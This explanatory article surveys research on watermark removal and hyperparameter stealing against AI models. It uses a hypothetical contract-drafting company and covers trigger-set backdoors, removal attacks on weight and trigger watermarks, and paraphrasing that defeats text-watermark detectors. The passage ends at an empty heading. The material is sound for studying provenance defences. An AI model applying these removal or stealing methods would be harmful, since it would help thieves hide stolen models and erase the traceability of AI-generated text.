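# Watermark removal and hyperparameter stealing as intellectual property threats to AI models

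## What can be stolen from an AI model, and where do watermarks and hyperparameters come in?

Watermark removal and hyperparameter stealing are two attacks on the intellectual property in an AI model. Someone who removes a watermark already has a copy of the model, or text or images it produced, and erases a hidden mark that would have let the owner recognise it. Someone who steals hyperparameters works out settings that the developer chose while building the model and kept secret. Much of the early research on both attacks dealt with image classifiers and simple regression models. Large language models cost far more to build, so their owners have more to lose.

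The weights, training recipe, architecture and outputs of an AI model are all worth stealing. Suppose a company called Pellworth sells access to a language model that drafts contracts. Customers pay per request and use the model through an API, an interface that lets them query it without receiving its weights. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the product. The training recipe is the data and settings that produced the weights. The architecture is the plan of the network, such as the number and width of its layers. The outputs are the drafts, which customers pay for and a rival can use to train its own model. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) divides the targets of model theft into almost the same categories: learned parameters, training hyperparameters, architecture and behaviour.

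### Parameters and hyperparameters

Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its outputs. To train a language model, software feeds it passages of text, measures how badly it predicted each next token (a word or a piece of a word), and shifts the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. The learning rate sets the size of each shift. The developer picks it before training, so it is a hyperparameter, a setting that is chosen rather than learned.

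The learning rate belongs to the training hyperparameters. So does regularisation strength, the target of Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, the first study of this kind of theft. Many algorithms look for the weights that minimise

loss + λ × regularisation term

where the loss measures errors on the training data and the regularisation term grows with the size of the weights. The hyperparameter λ balances the two. If λ is too small, the model fits accidents of its training data, and if it is too large, the model fits hardly anything.

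Architecture hyperparameters set the shape of the network, such as the number of layers and the hidden dimension, or width, which is the length of the internal vector that a language model computes for each token. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published these values for its models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The larger model, V4-Pro, has 61 layers, a hidden dimension of 7,168 and 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens with a peak learning rate of 0.0002.

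Decoding hyperparameters apply only when the finished model generates text. The model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and software turns the logits into probabilities. At temperature t, a token with logit u has a probability proportional to exp(u/t). If "shall" has a logit of 2, "will" has a logit of 1, and all other words are ignored, Pellworth's model writes "shall" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. Other decoding settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group whose combined probability reaches a chosen total.

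Finding good values for these numbers is expensive because the usual way to judge a value is to build or run a model with it and look at the result. Wang and Gong describe cross-validation, the standard method for choosing λ. The developer splits the data into, say, five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. Comparing ten candidate values this way takes fifty training runs. The cost is much higher for language models. In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 3,700 models to map how the best learning rate and batch size (the amount of text the model processes between two updates of its weights) depend on the size of the model and of its data. They used nearly a million hours of computing time on Nvidia H800 chips, which they value at over $1 million.

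Decoding settings, by contrast, are expensive to choose because people have to read the generated text. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (Naseh, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company that compares nine configurations by generating 100 paragraphs with each and showing every paragraph to 20 paid readers. At $3.50 a reading, that costs $63,000. The paper's attack recovered the settings for between $0.80 and $40 on four versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The researchers tested it on decoders they had set up themselves, not on another company's live product, and GPT-3 is now several generations old, so the comparison is better evidence of the incentive to steal settings than of today's risk.

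The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The remainder also paid for synthetic data and basic research, so it overstates the cost of finding good hyperparameters, but its size explains why a rival would want to know which experiments worked.

A secret of this kind can also lose its value when someone publishes a formula for it. Li and colleagues did this, and on a test model the values their formula suggested performed within 0.09% of the best result an exhaustive search could find. They also found that a value close to the optimum does nearly as well as the exact one. A thief who learns Pellworth's learning rate to four decimal places therefore gains little over a competitor who reads the literature, while settings with no published rule are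 worth more.

Many developers still disclose little about how they train and run their models. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores how much AI companies disclose, only IBM and Writer out of 14 companies revealed the amount of computing used in their final training run, and eight disclosed none of the five items about training data. According to Aboulalaâ (2026) in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, closed products do not disclose their decoding settings, and several leading models now refuse requests to change them.

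### Access, and the ways of making a copy

How much an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, which Pellworth's customers have, an attacker can send inputs to a model and see its outputs, but not its weights. With white-box access, an attacker can read and change the weights. Anyone can get white-box access to an open-weight model by downloading its weights, and a leak gives the same access to a closed model. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a leak from January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a large model to the sharing site Hugging Face. The head of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an internal model leaked by an employee of a business partner.

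Grey-box access lies between black-box and white-box access. Some APIs, for example, return probabilities along with the text, as GPT-3's did for the top tokens, and these reveal more about the model than the text alone. The probabilities are calculated from logits. A language model computes each logit by multiplying its internal vector, entry by entry, with a vector for the token in question and adding up the products. In V4-Pro, about 128,000 logits are computed from an internal vector of only 7,168 numbers. The length of that vector is the model's hidden dimension, and someone who sees enough logits can infer it.

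An attacker with either kind of access can make a surrogate model, which is a model derived from another by altering its weights or by training on its answers. Altering weights requires white-box access. The change may be as mild as fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, or pruning, which deletes weights that contribute little. Training on another model's answers is called distillation, and it requires only black-box access. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but they object when a competitor does it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil its models.

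### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a signal deliberately placed in a model or its outputs so that anyone with the key can detect it. Pellworth could put one in any of three places.

Pellworth could write a message into the weights by adjusting them during training so that a secret key, applied to them, yields a chosen string of bits. The model drafts contracts as before, but Pellworth can check for the message only with white-box access to the suspect model, which a rival running a copy behind an API is unlikely to grant.

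Pellworth could instead train its model to give chosen, unusual answers to a collection of secret inputs, called a trigger set, by mixing those inputs and answers into the training data. This is a backdoor used for a legitimate purpose. To check a suspected copy, Pellworth sends the triggers through the rival's public API and counts the expected replies.

The third place for a watermark is the model's output. As the model writes, the software favours certain tokens according to a secret rule. The bias is too slight for a reader to notice, but a detector with the key can find more of these tokens in the text than chance would explain. The mark stays in the text when it is copied, and it can be detected even when nobody knows which computer produced the text. But it doesn't show who holds the weights, and a thief who has them can run the model without the rule. Some researchers have therefore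 trained the model itself to favour these tokens, which puts the watermark in the weights. Xu and colleagues still count those methods as text watermarks, because their purpose is to trace text.

A fingerprint is a pattern, embedded or naturally present, that identifies a particular model and its descendants. Researchers use the word inconsistently. In *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same trigger technique called both "instructional fingerprinting" and "backdoor watermarking", and they would reserve "fingerprint" for naturally occurring traits. Xu and colleagues use it for both embedded and natural patterns. In this wider sense, Pellworth's trigger set is both a watermark and a fingerprint, while a distinctive statistical regularity in its weights that nobody planted is only a fingerprint.

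An owner must embed a watermark before releasing a model, but can take a natural fingerprint afterwards, even from a model that nobody marked. If Pellworth forgot the watermark, it would have to fine-tune or retrain the model to add one, as *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) notes for image generators, and copies already in circulation would still be unmarked. A natural fingerprint relies on resemblance, however, so Pellworth would have to argue that two models are too alike to have separate origins. Liu and colleagues therefore treat it as probabilistic evidence, a weaker kind than a match with a secret key.

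### What a watermark has to do

Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, a survey of watermarks for image classifiers, list what an ideal watermark needs. Four of their requirements matter most for what follows:

- **Fidelity:** the mark costs the model little accuracy. Pellworth's contracts must stay as good as they were.
- **Robustness:** surrogate models keep the mark, even after somebody has tried to get rid of it.
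- **Integrity:** models trained without access to the marked one do not show the mark.
- **Undetectability:** nobody can find the mark efficiently without the key. A thief who knows where it sits can aim at it.

The other two are capacity, the length of message a watermark can hold, and efficiency, the effort of embedding and reading it.

Robustness and integrity have to be judged together, because a detector that identified every model as Pellworth's would pass any robustness test but be worthless as evidence. In practice, both depend on how many matching bits Pellworth requires before it flags a model. Suppose it has embedded a 64-bit message. An unrelated model will match about half the bits by chance. If Pellworth requires at least 48 matches, and the bits of unrelated models behave like coin tosses, it will wrongly flag about one such model in 26,000. If it lowers the threshold to 40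 because rivals have damaged the message, it will wrongly flag about three in a hundred.

Two rates describe such a detector. The true positive rate is the share of marked items it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unmarked items it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a true positive rate means little without the false positive rate. Liu and colleagues recommend stating the true positive rate at a fixed maximum false positive rate. They also use the two rates to score attackers. A removal attack changes a model or an output so that its mark is undetectable but it remains useful. The attack succeeds as often as the detector misses a marked item. Spoofing, the opposite attack, produces content that carries someone else's watermark without their consent, and its success rate is how often the detector accepts a false claim.

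The words "while keeping it useful" matter in that definition because anyone can destroy a watermark by ruining the model. Lukas and colleagues count an attack as effective only if the surrogate model remains accurate, and as efficient only if it takes few resources compared with training a model from scratch. Someone with the resources to train their own model would have less reason to steal one.

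### Pellworth loses its evidence, then its know-how

Suppose an employee of one of Pellworth's customers leaks the weights, and a rival fine-tunes them, changes the name and opens a contract service. The theft is then complete. If Pellworth sends its trigger set to the new service and gets back the odd answers it planted, it can show them to a court as evidence. If the rival has first run a successful removal attack, the model gives ordinary replies to the triggers. The attack doesn't improve the rival's model and may make it slightly worse, but Pellworth can no longer use its watermark to prove where the model came from. It must rely instead on natural fingerprints, access logs or witnesses.

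A second rival has its own data and engineers, and wants Pellworth's hyperparameters rather than its weights so that it can skip the months Pellworth spent on tuning. It queries the API, estimates the temperature and perhaps the hidden dimension, and uses them in a model that it trains itself, without disrupting Pellworth's service. The rival's model contains none of Pellworth's weights and need not have been trained on any of its drafts, so even a robust watermarking scheme would leave nothing to detect in it. Pellworth can protect itself by revealing less information. Trade secret law can also help, but it covers valuable information only while its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

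Hyperparameters can be stolen even when the victim does not own the model. Wang and Gong had in mind cloud services that train a model on a customer's data and search for a good value of the hyperparameter λ, but do not disclose it. The customer may be free to download the finished weights. The customer can then work out λ from a cheap trial on a small sample and order the full training run with λ already set, to avoid paying for the search.

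One leak can enable both attacks. The first rival has Pellworth's weights on its own machines, so it can read the number of layers and the hidden dimension straight from the files. The learning rate and λ are not among the weights, but Oliynyk and colleagues point out that someone with full access to a model can work backwards from it to infer training hyperparameters.

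## Can a watermark in a neural network's weights or trained responses be removed?

A watermark can usually be removed. A thief who holds an image classifier's weights can remove most of the watermarks researchers have devised for such models. Removal typically costs a fraction of what it cost to train the model and lowers accuracy by a few percentage points or less. The same watermarks often survive ordinary changes such as light fine-tuning, which their inventors took as a sign of robustness. Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers, because they are cheap enough to train, watermark and attack repeatedly.

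### Writing a message into the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues introduced the first method in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They hid a string of bits in one layer of a network that classifies images. The layer contains many small grids of weights, called filters, and anyone can reorder them without changing the network's answers if they rearrange the next layer to match. The researchers therefore worked with the average of the filters, a list of 576 numbers that stays the same when the filters are reordered.

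The secret key is a table of random numbers, with one row for each bit of the message and one column for each averaged weight. To read bit j, the owner multiplies each averaged weight wᵢ by the number Xⱼᵢ in row j and adds up the products:

bit j = 1 if Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

In an unmarked network, these sums fall on either side of zero more or less by chance. To make them spell out a chosen message, Uchida and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

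total loss = task loss + λ × message loss

The message loss is high when a sum is on the wrong side of zero, and it shrinks as the sum moves to the correct side. The key stays fixed while training adjusts the weights to fit it.

This barely affects accuracy because many settings of a large network's weights work about equally well, and the penalty steers training towards one that also contains the message. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, the network's error rate was 7.97% with a 256-bit message and 8.04% without one. When the researchers instead forced the message into an already trained network, the error rate was 10.57% by the time every bit was readable.

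In tests, neither fine-tuning nor deleting the smallest 65% of the layer's weights, which contribute little to the sums, flipped any of the watermark's 256 bits. Deleting 80% flipped only two. Writing a second message over the first flipped 30.9% of the bits in the smallest layer tested and 0.4% in the largest. Even the worst result left about 177 bits correct. An unrelated network would match about 128, give or take 8, so the owner could still recognise the model.

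### Training the model on secret inputs

Reading that message requires access to the weights. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), Adi, Baum and colleagues put the mark in the model's answers instead. They collected 100 abstract pictures as a trigger set and assigned each one a random class, so a swirl of colour might be labelled "automobile". During training they added two of these pictures to every batch of 100 ordinary ones. The marked CIFAR-10 model gave the assigned class for all 100 triggers, while an unmarked model did so for seven. The marked model classified 93.81% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 93.42% for the unmarked one.

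They then tried to remove the mark by fine-tuning the model with as many images and as many passes through the data as the original training had used. Triggers included in training from the start survived, but many of those added to a finished model stopped working when the attacker reset the output layer and retrained all the layers. The researchers also adapted a marked network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, to a different task, CIFAR-10. It still gave 24% of the planted answers, compared with 0.1% expected by chance. But they had to reattach the model's original output layer to measure this, and an owner who can only query a rival's API cannot do that.

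Adi and colleagues also proved that nobody can remove such a mark, assuming that the backdoor is of a kind that resists removal and that the attacker has much less computing time than it takes to train a good model. They acknowledged that an attacker with unlimited computing power and data could always train a new model without the mark.

### How many matching answers prove a copy

Suppose Pellworth also sells a model that sorts scanned documents into ten types, and has trained it on 100 triggers with random labels. It sends the triggers to a rival's service and counts how many answers match those labels. If the rival's model is unrelated, each answer has a one in ten chance of matching, so the expected number of matches is 10, with a standard deviation of 3.

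Ninety matches would be overwhelming evidence, because the probability of at least that many by chance is less than one in 10⁷⁷. An unrelated model reaches 14 or more matches about 12% of the time, so 14 would be very weak evidence. The probability that it reaches 25 or more is about one in 76,000.

The calculation holds even if the rival's model favors certain labels. If it classifies every abstract picture as an invoice, a label drawn at random will still match its output one time in ten. But Pellworth must draw the labels before it sees the model's outputs, since otherwise it could copy them. Adi and colleagues therefore have the owner publish a cryptographic commitment in advance, which hides the triggers and their labels but prevents the owner from changing them later.

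A removal attack only has to reduce the number of planted answers a model gives to a level that an unmarked model might reach. Lukas and colleagues measured this level on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models and put the threshold for Adi's scheme at just over 15 matches in 100. This agrees well with the calculation that an unrelated model has a 4% chance of matching 16 or more. Someone who has stolen Pellworth's model must therefore spoil about 85 of the 100 answers.

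### Why removal works

Both kinds of watermark depend on spare capacity. A network has more weights than its task needs, so the owner can embed a message in the weights or train the network to give a hundred unusual answers without hurting its performance on that task. For the same reason, an attacker can often remove the watermark without hurting performance.

During fine-tuning, the loss no longer includes the message penalty or the triggers, so nothing stops the weights from drifting away from the mark. Gentle fine-tuning moves the weights too little to remove it. A harsher version first applies very strong regularisation, which moves the weights far from their old values and lowers accuracy, and then trains normally until accuracy recovers. The resulting network has a different solution to the same task, which may not contain the mark.

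An attacker can prune the neurons that ordinary images rarely activate, on the theory that those neurons respond to the watermark's triggers. If so, deleting them should barely affect the model's performance on ordinary images. In practice, the attacker often has to delete so many neurons to remove the watermark that this performance drops as well.

A thief can try to disable a watermark without changing the weights by blurring, compressing or redrawing each picture before passing it to the model. A dog is still recognisable, but a trigger that relies on a faint pattern of noise may stop working. This does not affect a message that the owner reads directly from the weights.

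An attacker can avoid the mark altogether by training a surrogate. The attacker has the marked model label a large collection of ordinary images, then trains a second network on those labels. The collection contains no triggers, so the second network never learns the odd answers to them. Its weights are also new, and if its architecture is different, the owner's key may not fit them.

The last approach is to reconstruct the secret triggers and make the model unlearn them. The attacker uses the marked model to search for inputs that resemble the triggers, then fine-tunes the model to answer those inputs differently.

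### The 2021 test of eleven schemes

Until 2021, inventors of watermarking schemes mostly tested their own schemes against a handful of attacks. Lukas and colleagues tested eleven schemes, including those of Uchida and Adi, against a much larger common set of attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They surveyed 29 methods, some of which nobody had tried as removal attacks before.

They defined success by a game between an owner and an attacker:

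1. The owner puts a watermark into a trained model.
2. The attacker receives the marked model and derives a surrogate from it.
3. A coin toss decides whether the owner is shown the surrogate or an unrelated model that never carried the mark.
4. The owner says which of the two it is.

The attacker wins if the owner does hardly better than guessing, so flagging every model does not help the owner.

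In the experiments, an attack counted as successful if the mark fell below the detection threshold and the surrogate lost no more than five percentage points of accuracy. The threshold allowed one false alarm in twenty. This favours the owner, since more marks would count as removed under a stricter threshold. Both sides could choose the best settings for their method from a range, so a scheme did not fail merely because of poor settings.

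The attacker also had the advantages of knowing the model's architecture and having unlimited computing time. They could use a third of the training images to modify a model, and all of the images, without the original labels, to train a surrogate.

No scheme withstood every attack. On CIFAR-10, the best attack on each scheme reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by about three points for entangled watermarks, which their inventors designed to carry over into surrogate models, and by at most two points for the others.

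Training a surrogate was the most effective approach, especially with transfer learning, in which the attacker takes a network already trained on other pictures and trains it further on the marked model's answers. The network has already learned general visual features, so it needs less training. It also doesn't need to copy the marked model's low-level features, or any mark in them. The researchers think this is why transfer learning removed some marks that survived when they trained a surrogate from scratch.

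Attacks that modify the model needed fewer resources and were nearly as successful. They removed every mark except the entangled one on ImageNet. Only weight shifting, which the researchers had designed for the purpose, removed Uchida's message. The owner reads this message from the average of the filters, and weight shifting pushes every filter away from that average. Reversing the average completely would flip every bit but ruin the model, so the attack goes only part of the way and then fine-tunes the model to recover accuracy. Altering the inputs often weakened a mark but seldom removed it.

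No single attack removed every mark on both datasets. Transfer learning came closest. The paper describes it as removing all the marks on CIFAR-10, although its results table shows one scheme, DAWN, surviving there. On ImageNet, two other marks survived it. But combining transfer learning with label smoothing, which makes the training labels less confident, removed all eleven marks on both datasets.

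The attacks were also cheap. Training the ImageNet model from scratch took about 100 hours on one Nvidia P100 chip and cost $43 at the cloud prices of the time, while transfer learning took 23 hours and cost about $10. On CIFAR-10, where full training took only an hour, some marks, including Adi's, disappeared in negligible time. Lukas and colleagues concluded that Adi's proof unrealistically assumes an attacker short of computing power. They are clearly right for models of this size, but the costs would be very different for a model that took months and thousands of chips to train.

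Data was a more serious obstacle. Transfer learning needed about 5,000 suitable images on CIFAR-10 and at least 500,000 on ImageNet. Surrogates trained from scratch on pictures of a different kind kept almost all the marks on CIFAR-10 and were too inaccurate to be useful on ImageNet.

### Removing a mark with almost no data

Three years later, *Neural Dehydration* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) greatly reduced the data needed to remove a watermark. Its attack reconstructs the trigger set and makes the model unlearn it, and the attacker does not need to know which watermarking scheme the owner used.

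The attack works because a marked model has memorised its triggers. Many image networks also store running averages of the signals that passed through each layer during training, and the triggers influenced those averages. For each class, the attacker starts with random images and adjusts them until the model assigns them to that class and they produce signals close to the stored averages. These images look nothing like real photographs, but they share features with the triggers. The attacker then fine-tunes the model so that it no longer assigns the generated images to their original classes.

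Unlearning all these images would make the model worse at its ordinary task, because the images also contain traces of normal pictures. Lu and colleagues therefore narrowed the attack in two ways. Some schemes give every trigger the same label, and a model marked this way predicts that class with unusually high confidence, even when noise is added to its inputs and weights. The attack looks for such a class and, if it finds one, targets only that class. It also separates the reconstructed images that resemble triggers from those that resemble normal pictures, and unlearns only the trigger-like ones.

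With 1,000 labelled images, 2% of the training set, the attack removed the watermarks of all ten trigger-based schemes tested on CIFAR-10. None of the five older attacks tested with the same images removed more than two without spoiling the model. For the five schemes that give all triggers the same label, the new attack needed no data and reduced accuracy by at most 5.5 percentage points.

For these figures, Lu and colleagues used a looser definition of success than Lukas and colleagues did, allowing the model to lose a tenth of its original accuracy. Removing Adi's mark with 1,000 images lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 86.0%. The earlier study would have counted that result, and the result for one other scheme, as failures. Adi's mark also survived when the attacker had only unlabelled images from another collection. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it and one other mark stayed above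 the detection threshold. A mark that gives each trigger its own random label is therefore harder to remove than one that maps all triggers to a single class.

### A guarantee, and its limits

In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) tried to escape the cycle of new watermarks and new attacks by proving that a watermark would survive. They added random noise to the weights while training the model on its triggers, so that the triggers would still work if the weights changed slightly. To check a suspect model, the owner makes many noisy copies of it, counts the planted answers each copy gives, and takes the median count.

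Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and an attacker moves the weights by a total distance of less than ε, where distance means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Then

median score after the attack ≥ score at percentile Φ(−ε/σ) before the attack

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ and ε are both 1, Φ(−1) is about 0.16. The owner finds the score that separates the worst 16% of noisy copies of the original model from the rest. However cleverly the attacker changes the weights within that distance, the median cannot fall below this score. In the best case on CIFAR-10, the guaranteed score was 51% of the triggers at a distance of 1, but only 5% at a distance of 1.2.

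Real attacks change the weights by much more than that. Even slow fine-tuning moved the CIFAR-10 model's weights by 2.85 in its first pass through the data, and they left the range covered by the guarantee before that pass was half done. Faster fine-tuning moved them by about 20.

Distance is also a poor measure of how much an attack harms a model. Bansal and colleagues found that the most damaging weight change of length 1.8 reduced the model's accuracy to 8%, which is no better than guessing. A guarantee covering every change up to that length would include useless models but miss ordinary fine-tuning, which moves the weights much further without harming the model.

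The guarantee has other gaps. It applies only if the owner can obtain the suspect model's weights, and it doesn't cover a surrogate trained from scratch. It also ensures only that the triggers will keep working, not that they prove ownership. And the method lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.3 percentage points, more than the 2021 removal attacks lowered the accuracy of the thief's model on that dataset.

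In practice, the watermark often survived well beyond its guaranteed distance. After 50 passes of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a check of the weights still found every trigger. When queried through an API, however, the model gave only 9% to 11% of the planted answers, about the rate expected by chance with ten classes. When the attacker combined distillation with strong regularisation, even the check of the weights found no triggers.

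### Repairs and new schemes in 2026

Some recent schemes still face only mild tests. *StealthMark* (2026) adds triggers to models that outline structures in medical images. Its mark remained detectable after pruning of up to half the weights and, in a separate test, after five passes of fine-tuning. *ArmSSL* (2026) marks encoders, which are networks that learn general visual features for others to adapt to their own tasks. Its mark survived fine-tuning, and pruning below 40% hardly affected it. Pruning 99% of the weights reduced the model's accuracy to between 10% and 25%, so the evidence no longer mattered. These results show that a mark can survive normal use, but they are weak evidence that it would survive a determined thief, since Uchida's message passed the same two tests in 2017 and weight shifting removed it four years later.

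Uchida and colleagues had warned that someone might restructure a network without changing what it computes. In 2023, an attack called neural structural obfuscation did this by adding dummy neurons that have no overall effect. For instance, if the next layer multiplies a neuron's output by 6, the attacker can replace that neuron with two copies and have the next layer multiply their outputs by 2 and 4. The total is the same, so the model loses no accuracy, but the weights are now in different positions and the owner's key is applied to the wrong ones.

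Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, found a way to reverse this obfuscation. The dummy neurons must cancel out or add up correctly wherever the network uses them, or its answers would change. That leaves regular patterns, such as neurons that always respond in proportion to each other. Their tool, CANON, finds these patterns by running a few test inputs through the network, then merges or deletes the surplus neurons. It made the watermarks readable again in every case they tested, without loss of accuracy.

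CANON undoes only changes of layout, so it cannot restore a mark that retraining has erased. It was also built for image networks and does not carry its corrections through attention layers, which are central to most language models.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEW*, addressed the weakness that Neural Dehydration exploits. A model trained to react to one trigger pattern also reacts to many similar patterns, and an attacker who reconstructs any of them can use it to make the model unlearn the watermark. Qiu and colleagues therefore train the model to give the planted label to pictures with the exact pattern and the true label to pictures with a slightly altered one. The model learns to react only to the exact pattern, so an approximate reconstruction no longer leads an attacker to the watermark. They report that the scheme resisted six removal attacks, and they paid particular attention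 to Neural Dehydration.

They did not test it against surrogate training, which had been the most effective approach in 2021, because they reasoned that an attacker with enough data and computing power for it would be more likely to build their own model. The $10 bill for the ImageNet attack suggests that computing power is not much of an obstacle. Data is a bigger one, because that attack needed at least half a million suitable images. But the images did not need labels, so the need for data offers little protection to a company whose kind of image is easy to collect online.

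## Does a watermark in generated text survive rewriting?

A watermark in generated text usually survives light editing, but a full paraphrase by another language model removes it from many texts. In four sets of measurements from 2026, detectors recognised more than nine in ten marked texts before paraphrasing. Afterwards, the share ranged from fewer than one in ten to about six in ten. The attacker needs only a copy of the text and a second model to reword it, not access to the original model's weights.

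### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the method that most later schemes build on. Suppose Pellworth's model has written "The Supplier" and must now choose the next token. The watermarking software works in five steps:

1. The model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
2. A secret key and the preceding token together determine the seed of a random number generator.
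3. The generator sorts the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
4. The software adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
5. It turns the logits into probabilities and draws the next token.

In the earlier example, "shall" had a logit of 2 and "will" a logit of 1, so the model wrote "will" 27% of the time. If "will" is green, "shall" is red and δ is 2, the share rises to 73%. The colours may be reversed after a different preceding token, so a reader doesn't see "will" favoured throughout the text.

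The detector doesn't need the model. It uses the key to rebuild the green list at each position and counts how many of the text's T tokens are green. If that count is G, the score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count in unmarked text. With γ = 0.25, an unmarked draft of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6. If the detector counts 110, z is 9.8. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which for this draft means at least 75 green tokens. Unmarked text should exceed that threshold only about three times in 100,000.

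If a rival rewrites the draft and the count falls to 62, z is 1.96, far below the threshold. About one in 40 unmarked texts would score that high by chance, so Pellworth could hardly accuse anyone based on that score.

A larger δ makes the watermark easier to detect. In tests on OPT-1.3B, a small language model, the detector found 99.4% of marked 200-token texts when δ was 2 and 73% when it was 1. A larger δ also makes the mark harder to remove, but at the extreme the model picks only green tokens and the writing suffers, as *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) notes. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a green-list watermark lowered a small model's scores on tasks that require exact answers, from 81% to 76% on school mathematics problems and from 55% to 46% on programming problems.

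### Short and predictable texts

The score grows with the square root of the text's length. If 55% of the tokens are green, as in the 200-token draft, a 30-token clause scores only 3.8 and escapes detection. In *WoE Wrote It?*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) detected about half of marked texts at 100 tokens with their own scheme. *VOW*'s scheme detected 94% at 100 tokens and 99.4% at 200. A quotation from a marked text may therefore be too short to detect, even if nobody has altered it.

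Predictable text carries little watermark signal, however long it is. After "Barack", a model is almost certain to write "Obama". If the logit of "Obama" is 10 higher than that of its only serious competitor, adding 2 to the competitor's logit lowers the probability of "Obama" only from 99.995% to 99.97%, so the word will almost certainly appear whatever its colour. In one example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the model reproduced a newspaper interview almost word for word, and the passage scored −1.13. Another passage, where the model had more freedom, scored 12.7. When they set aside the most predictable quarter of their 500 texts, the detector found the watermark in all the rest.

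This is a problem for Pellworth because contracts are full of standard clauses. Repetition can also cause false positives. If "shall" is green after "Supplier", every "Supplier shall" in the document adds a green token, and a human-written contract could pass the threshold by accident. Counting each combination of tokens only once fixes this. Luan and colleagues did so, and their detector wrongly flagged six of a million unmarked texts, compared with the ten or so allowed by the chosen threshold.

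### SynthID-Text and semantic watermarks

SynthID-Text, a watermark from Google DeepMind, works at the sampling step and leaves the logits unchanged. The model draws several candidates for the next token, and a keyed function computes a score for each one from the candidate and the tokens before it. A tournament using these scores picks the token that goes into the text. According to *Vaporizer* (Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026), the detector recomputes the scores and flags a text if their average exceeds about 0.5. The method also fails on predictable text, because a tournament between identical candidates has no effect. Luan and colleagues report that Google has used SynthID, which also covers images and other media, on more than ten billion pieces of content. Checking a text requires uploading it to Google's portal.

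Semantic watermarks are meant to survive rewriting. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested two, SIR and Adaptive. Both choose the favoured tokens based on the meaning of the preceding text rather than its exact words. If a rival changes "terminate" to "end", the meaning barely changes, so the lists of favoured tokens for the following positions should change little. However, the replacement word may itself not be a favoured token, and a rewrite that replaces most of the words still weakens the watermark. Adaptive also marks only positions where the model has many plausible choices, which helps preserve the quality of the text.

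### How rewriting dilutes the count

Someone rewriting the text doesn't know the green lists, so each new token is green with probability γ, as in unmarked text. The original surplus of green tokens remains only where both a token and the context that set its green list are unchanged. In the 200-token example, a fall from 110 green tokens to 62 means that about a fifth of these token-context pairs survived. About two-fifths would have to survive for the text to stay above the detection threshold.

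A watermark therefore survives rewriting better when fewer preceding tokens set the list. Suppose a rival replaces 30% of the tokens at random. If one preceding token sets the list, 49% of the pairs stay intact (0.7 × 0.7) and z falls from 9.8 to about 4.8, which is still high enough to detect the watermark. If four preceding tokens set it, only 17% of the five-token combinations stay intact (0.7⁵) and z falls to about 1.6, which is too low.

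*Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao et al., 2023) instead uses one fixed green list for the whole text. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes this as a simplified version of the original scheme, in which the green list itself is the secret key. Changing one word then doesn't affect whether its neighbours are green, so the same 30% replacement would leave z at about 6.9.

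Experiments with word substitution roughly support this. Luan and colleagues replaced 30% of the nouns, verbs and other eligible words with synonyms. Their own scheme, two versions of the green-list watermark and a scheme with a neural detector each still detected more than 85% of marked texts when the texts were long enough. Synonym substitution had a larger effect in *RMCW* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), where it reduced detection of the green-list watermark from 99.7% to 69.5% on texts of up to 500 tokens.

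Translating a text into another language and back does little harm to its watermark. Ng and colleagues used small translation models to translate texts watermarked with a fixed green list into French, German and Spanish and back, and the average score fell from 8.4 to between 6.0 and 6.5. A translation is meant to stay close to the original, so many of the same words come back. Substituting synonyms lowered the average score further, to 5.5, but multiplied the number of grammatical errors by nine.

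A paraphraser can change sentence structure as well as vocabulary, and it writes fluently. On the same texts, the paraphrasing model Pegasus lowered the average score to 0.9 and made almost no grammatical errors.

### The 2026 measurements

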